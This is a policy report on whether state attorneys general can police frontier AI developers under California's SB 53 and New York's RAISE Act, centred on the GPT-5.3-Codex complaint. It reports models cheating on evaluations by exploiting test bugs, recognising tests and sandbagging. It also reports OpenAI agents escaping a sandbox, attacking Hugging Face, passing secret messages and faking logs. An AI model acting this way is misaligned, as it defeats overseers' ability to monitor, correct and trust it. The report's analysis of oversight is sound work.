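# Can State Attorneys General and Other Generalist Enforcers Police Frontier AI Developers?

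## What attorneys general do, and what an AI safety claim asks them to check

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. The attorney general advises state agencies and the legislature, represents the state in court and sues on the public's behalf. *What Attorneys General Do*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), lists duties including criminal appeals, environmental enforcement, antitrust, utility regulation, child support and charitable trusts. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?*. The governor makes the appointment in five others, the legislature in Maine and the state supreme court in Tennessee.

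State attorneys general's offices are generalist enforcers, meaning public bodies that enforce broad laws across all industries rather than specialising in one technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the best-known federal example. State attorneys general matter for AI because California and New York rely on them to enforce laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish how they manage severe risks. Enforcement works only if the lawyers in these offices can tell a true claim about safety testing from a false one.

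### How a consumer-protection case runs

Most offices have a consumer protection division. *Consumer Protection* (Stempson 2018), a chapter of NAAG's handbook, explains that there is no standard way to build one. Some divisions enforce only the state's consumer statutes. Others also handle antitrust, securities, utilities, charities and tobacco, and some represent state agencies, such as the insurance department. Since no division can pursue everything, its chief considers how many consumers are affected, how they are affected, and the case's value as precedent and even as publicity. The chief therefore has to weigh a case about an AI developer's safety tests against cases about car defects and annuities sold to the elderly.

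Many cases begin with complaints. Staff review each one, and many offices offer voluntary mediation by a neutral third party, according to NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101*. A run of similar complaints can prompt an investigation. Complaints are a poor way to detect false safety claims, because a customer can tell that a refund has not arrived but cannot tell whether a developer ran a test as described. An office is more likely to hear of such a problem from a journalist, an outside researcher or an employee.

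The office's main tool at the next stage is the investigative subpoena, which many states call a civil investigative demand. It lets the attorney general demand documents, and in many states sworn statements and written answers, before filing suit. Most plaintiffs must file suit before they can get the other side's documents, which is why Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law-school course text, lists this power among those that most civil litigants lack. Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises companies on such demands, warns in *State Attorney General Civil Investigative Demands* that even partial non-compliance can have serious consequences.

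Many investigations end in settlement, and Stempson distinguishes two forms. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the state files no complaint, though many states require the parties to file the assurance itself in court. If the company later breaks it, the breach is typically prima facie evidence of a violation, which proves the state's case unless the company rebuts it. In a consent decree, the state files a complaint, often on the same day as the settlement, and a court can punish a breach as contempt. Both are consent orders in the broad sense that the company accepts duties, often without admitting fault. Without a settlement, the state sues, both sides exchange evidence and expert reports, and a judge or jury decides. Remedies include injunctions, civil penalties and restitution to consumers.

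States often pool their work. A few lead states and an executive committee do most of it while the others participate, so a small office can join a case it could not have built alone.

### Proving that a claim misled

Most of these cases rest on a deceptive-practices law, which every state has. These laws forbid deceptive conduct in consumer transactions across industries, and many also forbid unfair or unconscionable conduct. Their strength varies. *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018), a report by the non-profit National Consumer Law Center, graded all of them on criteria that included whether the state must prove that a business acted knowingly or intentionally. It found that legislatures and courts in dozens of states had narrowed their laws or exempted entire industries.

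The FTC set out the usual test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, and many states apply that test or something close to it. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Under the federal test, the enforcer does not have to show that the company meant to mislead or that anyone was hurt.

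Proving that a product is dangerous is a different job. It usually takes evidence of a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, with experts on each side. Whether a product is safe also doesn't settle whether the company described it truthfully. The states' 2013 settlement with Toyota shows how this distinction helps a generalist. Thirty attorneys general had investigated sudden, uncontrolled acceleration in Toyota cars. According to Stempson, they asserted that the company had failed to inform regulators or warn consumers about the problem. Toyota paid the states $29 million, plus restitution, and accepted a ban on misrepresenting vehicle safety. The allegation concerned what Toyota had told people, which is much easier to litigate than the engineering question of why a given car had accelerated.

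Unfairness claims fall between the two. Under the federal test, the enforcer must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, so it again needs evidence of harm.

In these civil cases, the state ordinarily has to prove its claims by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. This standard is far lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial, so a court can find that a statement about a test was probably misleading even while experts disagree about the science of testing.

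Enforcers can also use the substantiation rule, which requires a company to have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC's 1984 policy statement makes the amount of evidence depend on, among other things, the type of claim, the consequences if it is false, the cost of obtaining proof and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that says "tests prove" something must have at least the tests it advertises. Under this rule, the state doesn't have to show that the claim is false. It can ask to see the evidence the company had on the day it published the claim, and inadequate evidence is enough to establish a violation. The rule developed around advertising, however, and a developer could argue that a technical safety report is not an advertisement and that few consumers read it.

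### What developers claim

Frontier developers make their safety claims mainly in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. A system card is released with a particular model and describes its safety tests and their results. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, use of the model inside the company, biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, safeguards and threat modelling.

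OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI rated the largest model in the series, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High capability in the Cybersecurity domain, but below Critical". A model is Critical in that domain if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

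The rating affects which safeguards OpenAI must apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when this later model did reach Critical, the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI also committed to monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including training and evaluation, and to having government agencies and selected safety organisations test it. A lower rating is cheaper and faster for the developer, so an enforcer has a reason to look at how the company arrived at it.

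### Why a test result is hard to read

The rating is based on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, run to support a claim about risk. In one simple kind, the tester puts a secret string on a computer running vulnerable software and checks whether the model can break in and retrieve it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 63 challenges of this general type, chosen because an earlier model had mostly failed them, and Sol scored 96.7%.

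Such a score depends on the tools, computing budget and number of attempts the testers choose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a simulated attack on a corporate network ten times, and it succeeded seven times. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, succeeded twice. A tester who had run GPT-5.5 only once would most likely have reported that it could not do the task.

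Scoring rules matter just as much. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge and uses an expert baseline of 80% as its indicative threshold. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% when its refusals counted as wrong answers and 83.8% when they counted as right ones, so the scoring rule determined whether it exceeded the threshold. To its credit, OpenAI discloses both scores, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect the other.

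A starker case comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that estimates how long a software task a model can complete on its own, measured in human working time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, as R&D World reported, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it did not consider any of the figures robust.

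The version tested also matters, because a developer may change a model's safeguards between the test and the release, or give testers a variant without them. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its release. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The claim that the model refuses such requests was thus true of only one of these variants, though they appeared within weeks of each other under the same product name. Testers can also score the wrong model without noticing. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered prompts to Claude Fable 5 that tripped a safety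 filter. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out when this had happened, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, but this does not show that the model does so unprompted. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of that model's system card, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

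### Four levels of checking

An enforcer can check a safety claim at four levels, and every case in the sections that follow has a place on them.

| Level | Question | Evidence needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication check | Does the required document exist, is it complete and was it on time? | The document, its dates, saved copies | Careful reading against a list of duties |
| Records check | Does the public statement match the company's own records and conduct? | Test logs, drafts, internal messages, testimony | Investigators and litigators, with some engineering help |
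| Test-validity check | Does the test measure what the company says it measures? | Test design, raw results, access to the version tested | Specialists in evaluation and in the field concerned |
| Safety judgement | Is the risk that remains acceptable? | All of the above, plus estimates of threats, safeguards and benefits | Expertise in risk, and the authority to set a standard |

One example is the claim that OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattack ability and that the model stayed below the Critical threshold. For the publication check, a lawyer needs the framework, the system card and the relevant dates. The card exists, states the threshold and describes the tests. The one difficulty is that developers edit these pages after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026 and changed it on three later dates that month, once to correct results from a misconfigured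 health evaluation. An office that wants to hold a company to its original statements has to save a copy on the day of release.

The records check starts with the wording of the claim. OpenAI wrote that the model produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the tested projects "in standard configurations". Even an investigator who doesn't understand exploits can ask what the other configurations were, whether anyone ran them and what happened. The subpoena would cover the logs of every run, drafts of the passage, messages among the staff who settled the rating and correspondence with outside testers. If the logs showed a successful exploit that the card left out, the state would have most of a deception case, and the company's own engineers would be the state's best witnesses. Nothing public suggests that such a record exists. OpenAI would point out that it wrote of "treating"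 the model as below Critical, which sounds more like a judgement than a fact, and courts are less willing to find an opinion false. An email showing that the staff believed otherwise would weaken that defence considerably.

Even if the records match, the test may be a poor one. OpenAI's main evidence against a Critical rating was an internal evaluation called VulnLMP, in which the model used a large computing budget to search for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Over several days it found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control over them, but it never built a complete working attack. Whether that result is enough depends on whether the chosen projects were representative of "many" critical systems, and whether better tools or another week would have produced a complete attack. No lawyer can answer those questions alone. VulnLMP is also relevant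 mainly to the part of the Critical definition about finding and exploiting flaws, and much less to the part about attacking hardened targets from a broad goal.

Outside test results help, within limits. Irregular, a security laboratory, gave GPT-5.6 Sol nine challenges of its hardest grade, and the model solved none. With so few challenges, a model that had a 28% chance of solving each one independently would still fail all nine about one time in twenty. AISI also said its simulated networks were simpler and smaller than real ones. Better evidence came in December 2026, when the institute published results from a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that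 the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring ability but not for predicting what the public version will do. The result supports OpenAI's July rating, but it came about five months after the card, from a specialist body with access to the models that an attorney general does not ordinarily have.

Substantiation lets the state challenge the claim at this level without rerunning any tests. The state would argue that specialists at the time would not have regarded the company's tests as adequate support for the claim. It would still need specialists willing to testify to that, and OpenAI would bring its own.

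Whether a model is safe is a separate question, because a model can fall below the Critical threshold and still be dangerous. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover serious unknown flaws in widely used products, including one that let read-only users of a database alter and delete its data. OpenAI released the model with added safeguards and argued that defenders should have such tools too. The threshold cannot be used to settle whether that trade was acceptable, because OpenAI set it. Developers also revise their own judgements. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An attorney general could check whether Anthropic's staff believed the risk was "low" when they published that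 assessment, but deceptive-practices law offers no standard for deciding whether a low risk is acceptable. A state that wants that question answered has to bring an unfairness or product-liability claim, or pass a statute that sets a limit.

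## California's frontier AI law and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first US state law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. Five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog group accused the company of breaking the law. Most of the evidence is in documents OpenAI published, so the case gives a fair idea of how much a lawyer can establish by reading a developer's public documents.

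### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, which are single arithmetical steps such as multiplications. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

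SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report with each model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. Against a smaller company, the attorney general would have to use another statute, most obviously California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state sue over any unlawful business practice. SB 53 does not prevent such a suit, because its duties add to existing law.

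The Act deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Act therefore does not cover a chatbot that harms its users one at a time. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

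### What a large developer has to do

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

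The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena should still be able to obtain it.

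The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police rather than OES. The developer must also send OES confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

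SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The usual test for deception has no such exception, so SB 53's prohibition is narrower.

Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Employees can sue if it does.

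Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the large category, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether a month without a required safeguard is one violation or thirty.

The duties fall on the four levels of checking as follows.

| Duty | Publication check | Records check | Test-validity check | Safety judgement |
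|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Does it cover all ten subjects? | Did staff do what it promises? | Only if it promises a test of a certain quality | No |
| Publish a transparency report | Was it complete by release day? | Do the summaries match the assessments? | Rarely | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Did the report arrive in time? | When did staff discover the incident? | Sometimes, to decide whether the event qualifies | No |
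| Send summaries on internal use | Did they arrive on schedule? | Do they match the assessments? | Rarely | No |
| Make no false statements | No | What did the company know? | Sometimes, to decide whether its belief was reasonable | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Did staff receive notice of their rights? | Why did the company punish the employee? | No | No |

Enforcing the incident duty involves more than checking deadlines, because deciding what counts as an incident can take technical skill. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. An OES official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*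 explains that the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Under SB 53, the developer is the first to decide whether that was the relevant kind of deception and how much it raised the risk. OES decides next, and the attorney general may never consider the question.

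No duty in the Act requires a safety judgement. A developer must explain its thresholds, but the Act does not require anyone to decide whether they are strict enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis for the final hearing, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards. The legislature did declare that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but that phrase is in the bill's findings, which are not binding.

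### What lawmakers removed

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did reach the fourth level. It was written by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required outside audits and allowed the attorney general to demand unredacted safety records. The maximum penalty for a first offence would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based his next bill on their report.

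Senator Scott Wiener announced the new version in a press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That version had already dropped the ban on unsafe releases, but it gave the attorney general a much larger role than the final Act does. Developers would have sent their incident reports to the attorney general, who could also have issued regulations adjusting which developers the law covered. Independent audits would have begun in 2030, and penalties could have reached $10 million.

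The September amendments sent incident reports to OES instead. They gave the work on definitions to the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations to the legislature. They also deleted the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments added the good-faith exception, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and took internal-use assessments out of public view. The committee said the changes addressed "opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

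The attorney general thus kept the job of suing but lost much of the information that would show when to sue. The Act lets OES share incident reports with other state agencies but has no matching provision for internal-use summaries. The attorney general can still send a subpoena but needs some reason to suspect a problem. The main objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is that without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

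The amendments also narrowed the supply of tips by removing contractors from the whistleblower provisions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the limits on who qualifies. Those limits do leave a gap, but it is smaller than the title suggests, because an older California statute already protects employees in general when they report a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. An ordinary engineer who tells the attorney general that the company broke its framework is therefore protected. The same engineer has a much weaker position when reporting a danger that breaks no law, and many dangers will break no law because SB 53 sets no safety standards.

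### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. To enforce that ban, the attorney general would have had to judge whether a model's risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

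The final Act drops the ban. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a repeat offender faces a higher maximum than in California. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The attorney general brings the suits, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. New York has no enforcement record yet because the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

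Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. OpenAI backed both the New York and Illinois laws, which have stronger requirements than SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks. It succeeded in 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model.

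OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at that level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. Some safeguards protect against misuse by customers, and the system card describes these at length. Others protect against misalignment, the possibility that the model deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before release. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, along with OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" it had complied.

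The dispute is over when the framework requires misalignment safeguards. Ten months earlier, when OpenAI issued the current version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong commentary, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger those safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project relies on roughly the same reading. The "probably" helps OpenAI a little, because it shows that an attentive reader with no stake in the later dispute found the text not entirely clear.

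OpenAI explained its own reading in a note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant that they are necessary when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which OpenAI believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that the card's introduction mentions activating the safeguards associated with a High rating, while the qualification appears on page 29.

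If a court rejected OpenAI's reading, the company would have few factual arguments left. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after that use had taken place. OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. A lawyer without technical training could see why that admission is important.

If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests showed it did not and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The card contains some evidence for OpenAI's claim. Irregular, the outside security laboratory, tested the model on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none. On other challenges it sometimes stopped early, often because it asked for hints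 or gave up, contrary to its instructions.

The same card contains evidence on the other side. OpenAI concluded from the network simulations that the model showed "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence is inconclusive because a model can improve and still lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges that it has neither a robust test nor a threshold for that capability, so even a specialist with full access would first have to decide how much autonomy is enough.

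OpenAI also applied different standards to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, the model would have needed the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. In the card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, reported low rates of covert deception but enough skill at sabotage that developers should place less confidence in safety arguments resting mainly on what a model cannot do. Apollo's sabotage tests were short and used explicit instructions to do harm, so they provide little evidence about autonomy over long periods.

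### What an attorney general could do with it

SB 53 gives the office two ways to bring such a case. It could allege that OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework, or that its statements about compliance were misleading. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so an honest misreading of the framework would not automatically excuse a failure to follow it. OpenAI would argue that it read the framework correctly. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and it is unclear whether a judge would apply that rule.

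The best evidence would be in OpenAI's files. Drafts of the framework from early 2025 might show that its writers always meant to require both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, which would strongly support the company's defense. Messages from January 2026 might instead show that staff treated the safeguards as mandatory until the release date approached. Investigators review internal documents like these in every industry, and they could do so here without measuring the model's autonomy.

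The law also requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the modified version and its justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented its note as a clarification and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions. If the note changed the framework, the company had until early March 2026 to publish the revised text. To decide whether it did, the office must return to the disputed wording, but checking what OpenAI published by the deadline takes an afternoon.

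The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No later developments in the complaint appear to be public. When Fortune (2026) covered the episode again in July, it still described an accusation by safety experts and a denial by OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and, in November, sued OpenAI over it. Outsiders can't tell whether his office rejected the Codex complaint, set it aside for a larger case or is still working on it.

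### Should the law set a standard?

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called a violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law only requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, describe it honestly and change it openly when they need to. Such a law gives developers a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to break. According to an index by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. The index doesn't show that SB 53 caused this, and competition may explain it as well as legal caution does.

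Supporters reply that nobody yet knows what the standard should be. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents the law as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that rules made too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and publish the evidence, and lets government check it. The experts whose work preceded the Act pointed to the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about lung cancer. On this view, getting companies to write down what they know is valuable even before anyone can judge it.

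The Codex dispute offers evidence for both sides. Anyone can now read OpenAI's admission that it has no robust test for an ability its safeguards depend on, which is the kind of evidence supporters want. But OpenAI was publishing system cards before SB 53, so the law isn't solely responsible for such disclosures. The law is weaker on verification than on disclosure. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

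Newsom's office answers that the Act "was designed to be updated". But in the annual review the Act requires, the Department of Technology only has to consider the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. It has no duty to propose safety standards or a lower threshold for incident reports. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 OpenAI itself asked California to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI. Depending on what the agencies write, those rules could eventually supply the missing standard. Wiener has predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

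### Federal efforts to override state laws

A valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. SB 53 expressly provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also allows OES to designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, which developers may then follow instead.

Congress has rejected broad pre-emption more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed later that year. President Donald Trump turned to executive action. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes a draft executive order that would have cut funding to states with laws like SB 53, which the draft called a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". The order Trump signed in December 2025 directed the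 Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It might argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce or compels companies to speak. A direct conflict with federal law is difficult to argue without a federal statute on frontier AI.

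The attacks of summer 2026 made some companies more willing to accept regulation, but Congress remained deadlocked in August, according to The Next Web, and the administration kept trying to stop states from acting alone. OpenAI wants the states to adopt compatible laws that Congress later turns into a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expected a federal law in early 2027. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's review of the bills Newsom considered in September, describes a "growing tension" in US AI governance. SB 53 was still in force in November, when Ziosi and colleagues published advice on implementing it. At the start of December 2026, the best prospect for pre-emption was therefore the new Congress that convenes in January.

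How much enforcement power state attorneys general would lose depends on what Congress writes. A law that displaced only AI-specific state statutes would end California's requirement that developers publish a framework and follow it, but would leave deceptive-practices law alone. Attorneys general could still sue over false claims about safety testing, though developers would be freer to make no claims about it.

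## Staff and budgets for enforcing AI law

California's attorney general runs the state's Department of Justice. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, the department estimated that it would need eight people to enforce the bill. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's cost, puts the department's estimate at about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and the eight staff, who would be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the Consumer Protection Section. The department said it could not absorb the cost and would need new funding.

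The department based its estimate on the July draft, which gave it more work than the final law did. Under that draft, it would have received the incident reports and audit summaries, published an annual summary of the incidents, and been able to sue auditors as well as developers. The September amendments removed all this, but the department's request hardly changed. The governor's budget proposal still asked for eight positions, at $2,204,000 in 2026-27 and $2,137,000 a year after that, according to the Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety's *Hearing Agenda* (2026). The department therefore has more time for investigations than the original estimate implied, although it still has to review whistleblower complaints and report on them to the legislature every year.

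### What the 2026-27 budget provides

The final budget agreement with the governor granted the department's request for eight positions, at a cost of $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million in later years, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). OES received two positions and $618,000 a year to set up one channel for incident reports and another for developers' confidential summaries of internal-use risks. The cost estimates that lawmakers saw before passing SB 53 left out the OES work because the amendments came late, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

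The Department of Technology asked for one IT manager and $360,000 in one-time money for temporary staff or consultants. Under SB 53, the department must review definitions annually, assess the risks that frontier models pose to the state, follow federal and international standards, and consult researchers and companies (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). The manager would also be the main contact for OES and the attorney general. If the department gets this post, the state will have added eleven positions in three agencies for SB 53.

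The table compares these amounts with other new funding in the same budget. The Department of Technology's figures come from its request, and the rest come from the final agreement, except for some position counts, which come from the governor's proposal.

| Purpose | Agency | New positions | Funding in 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce SB 53 | Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Receive SB 53 incident reports and summaries | OES | 2 | $618,000 |
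| Review SB 53 definitions | Department of Technology | 1 | $360,000 plus the post |
| Enforce labelling of AI-made content (AB 853) | Department of Justice | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Enforce social media warning labels (AB 56) | Department of Justice | 2 | $595,000 |
| Pursue illegal online gambling | Department of Justice | 3 | $1.1 million |
| Handle more antitrust work | Department of Justice | Not given | $14.3 million |

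The antitrust funding is more than six times the SB 53 funding. It falls to $10.5 million by 2029-30, still above the $8 million a year that the legislature provided for the same purpose in 2023. Antitrust cases resemble a case against a frontier developer in some ways, since the defendants are large companies and the evidence is often technical.

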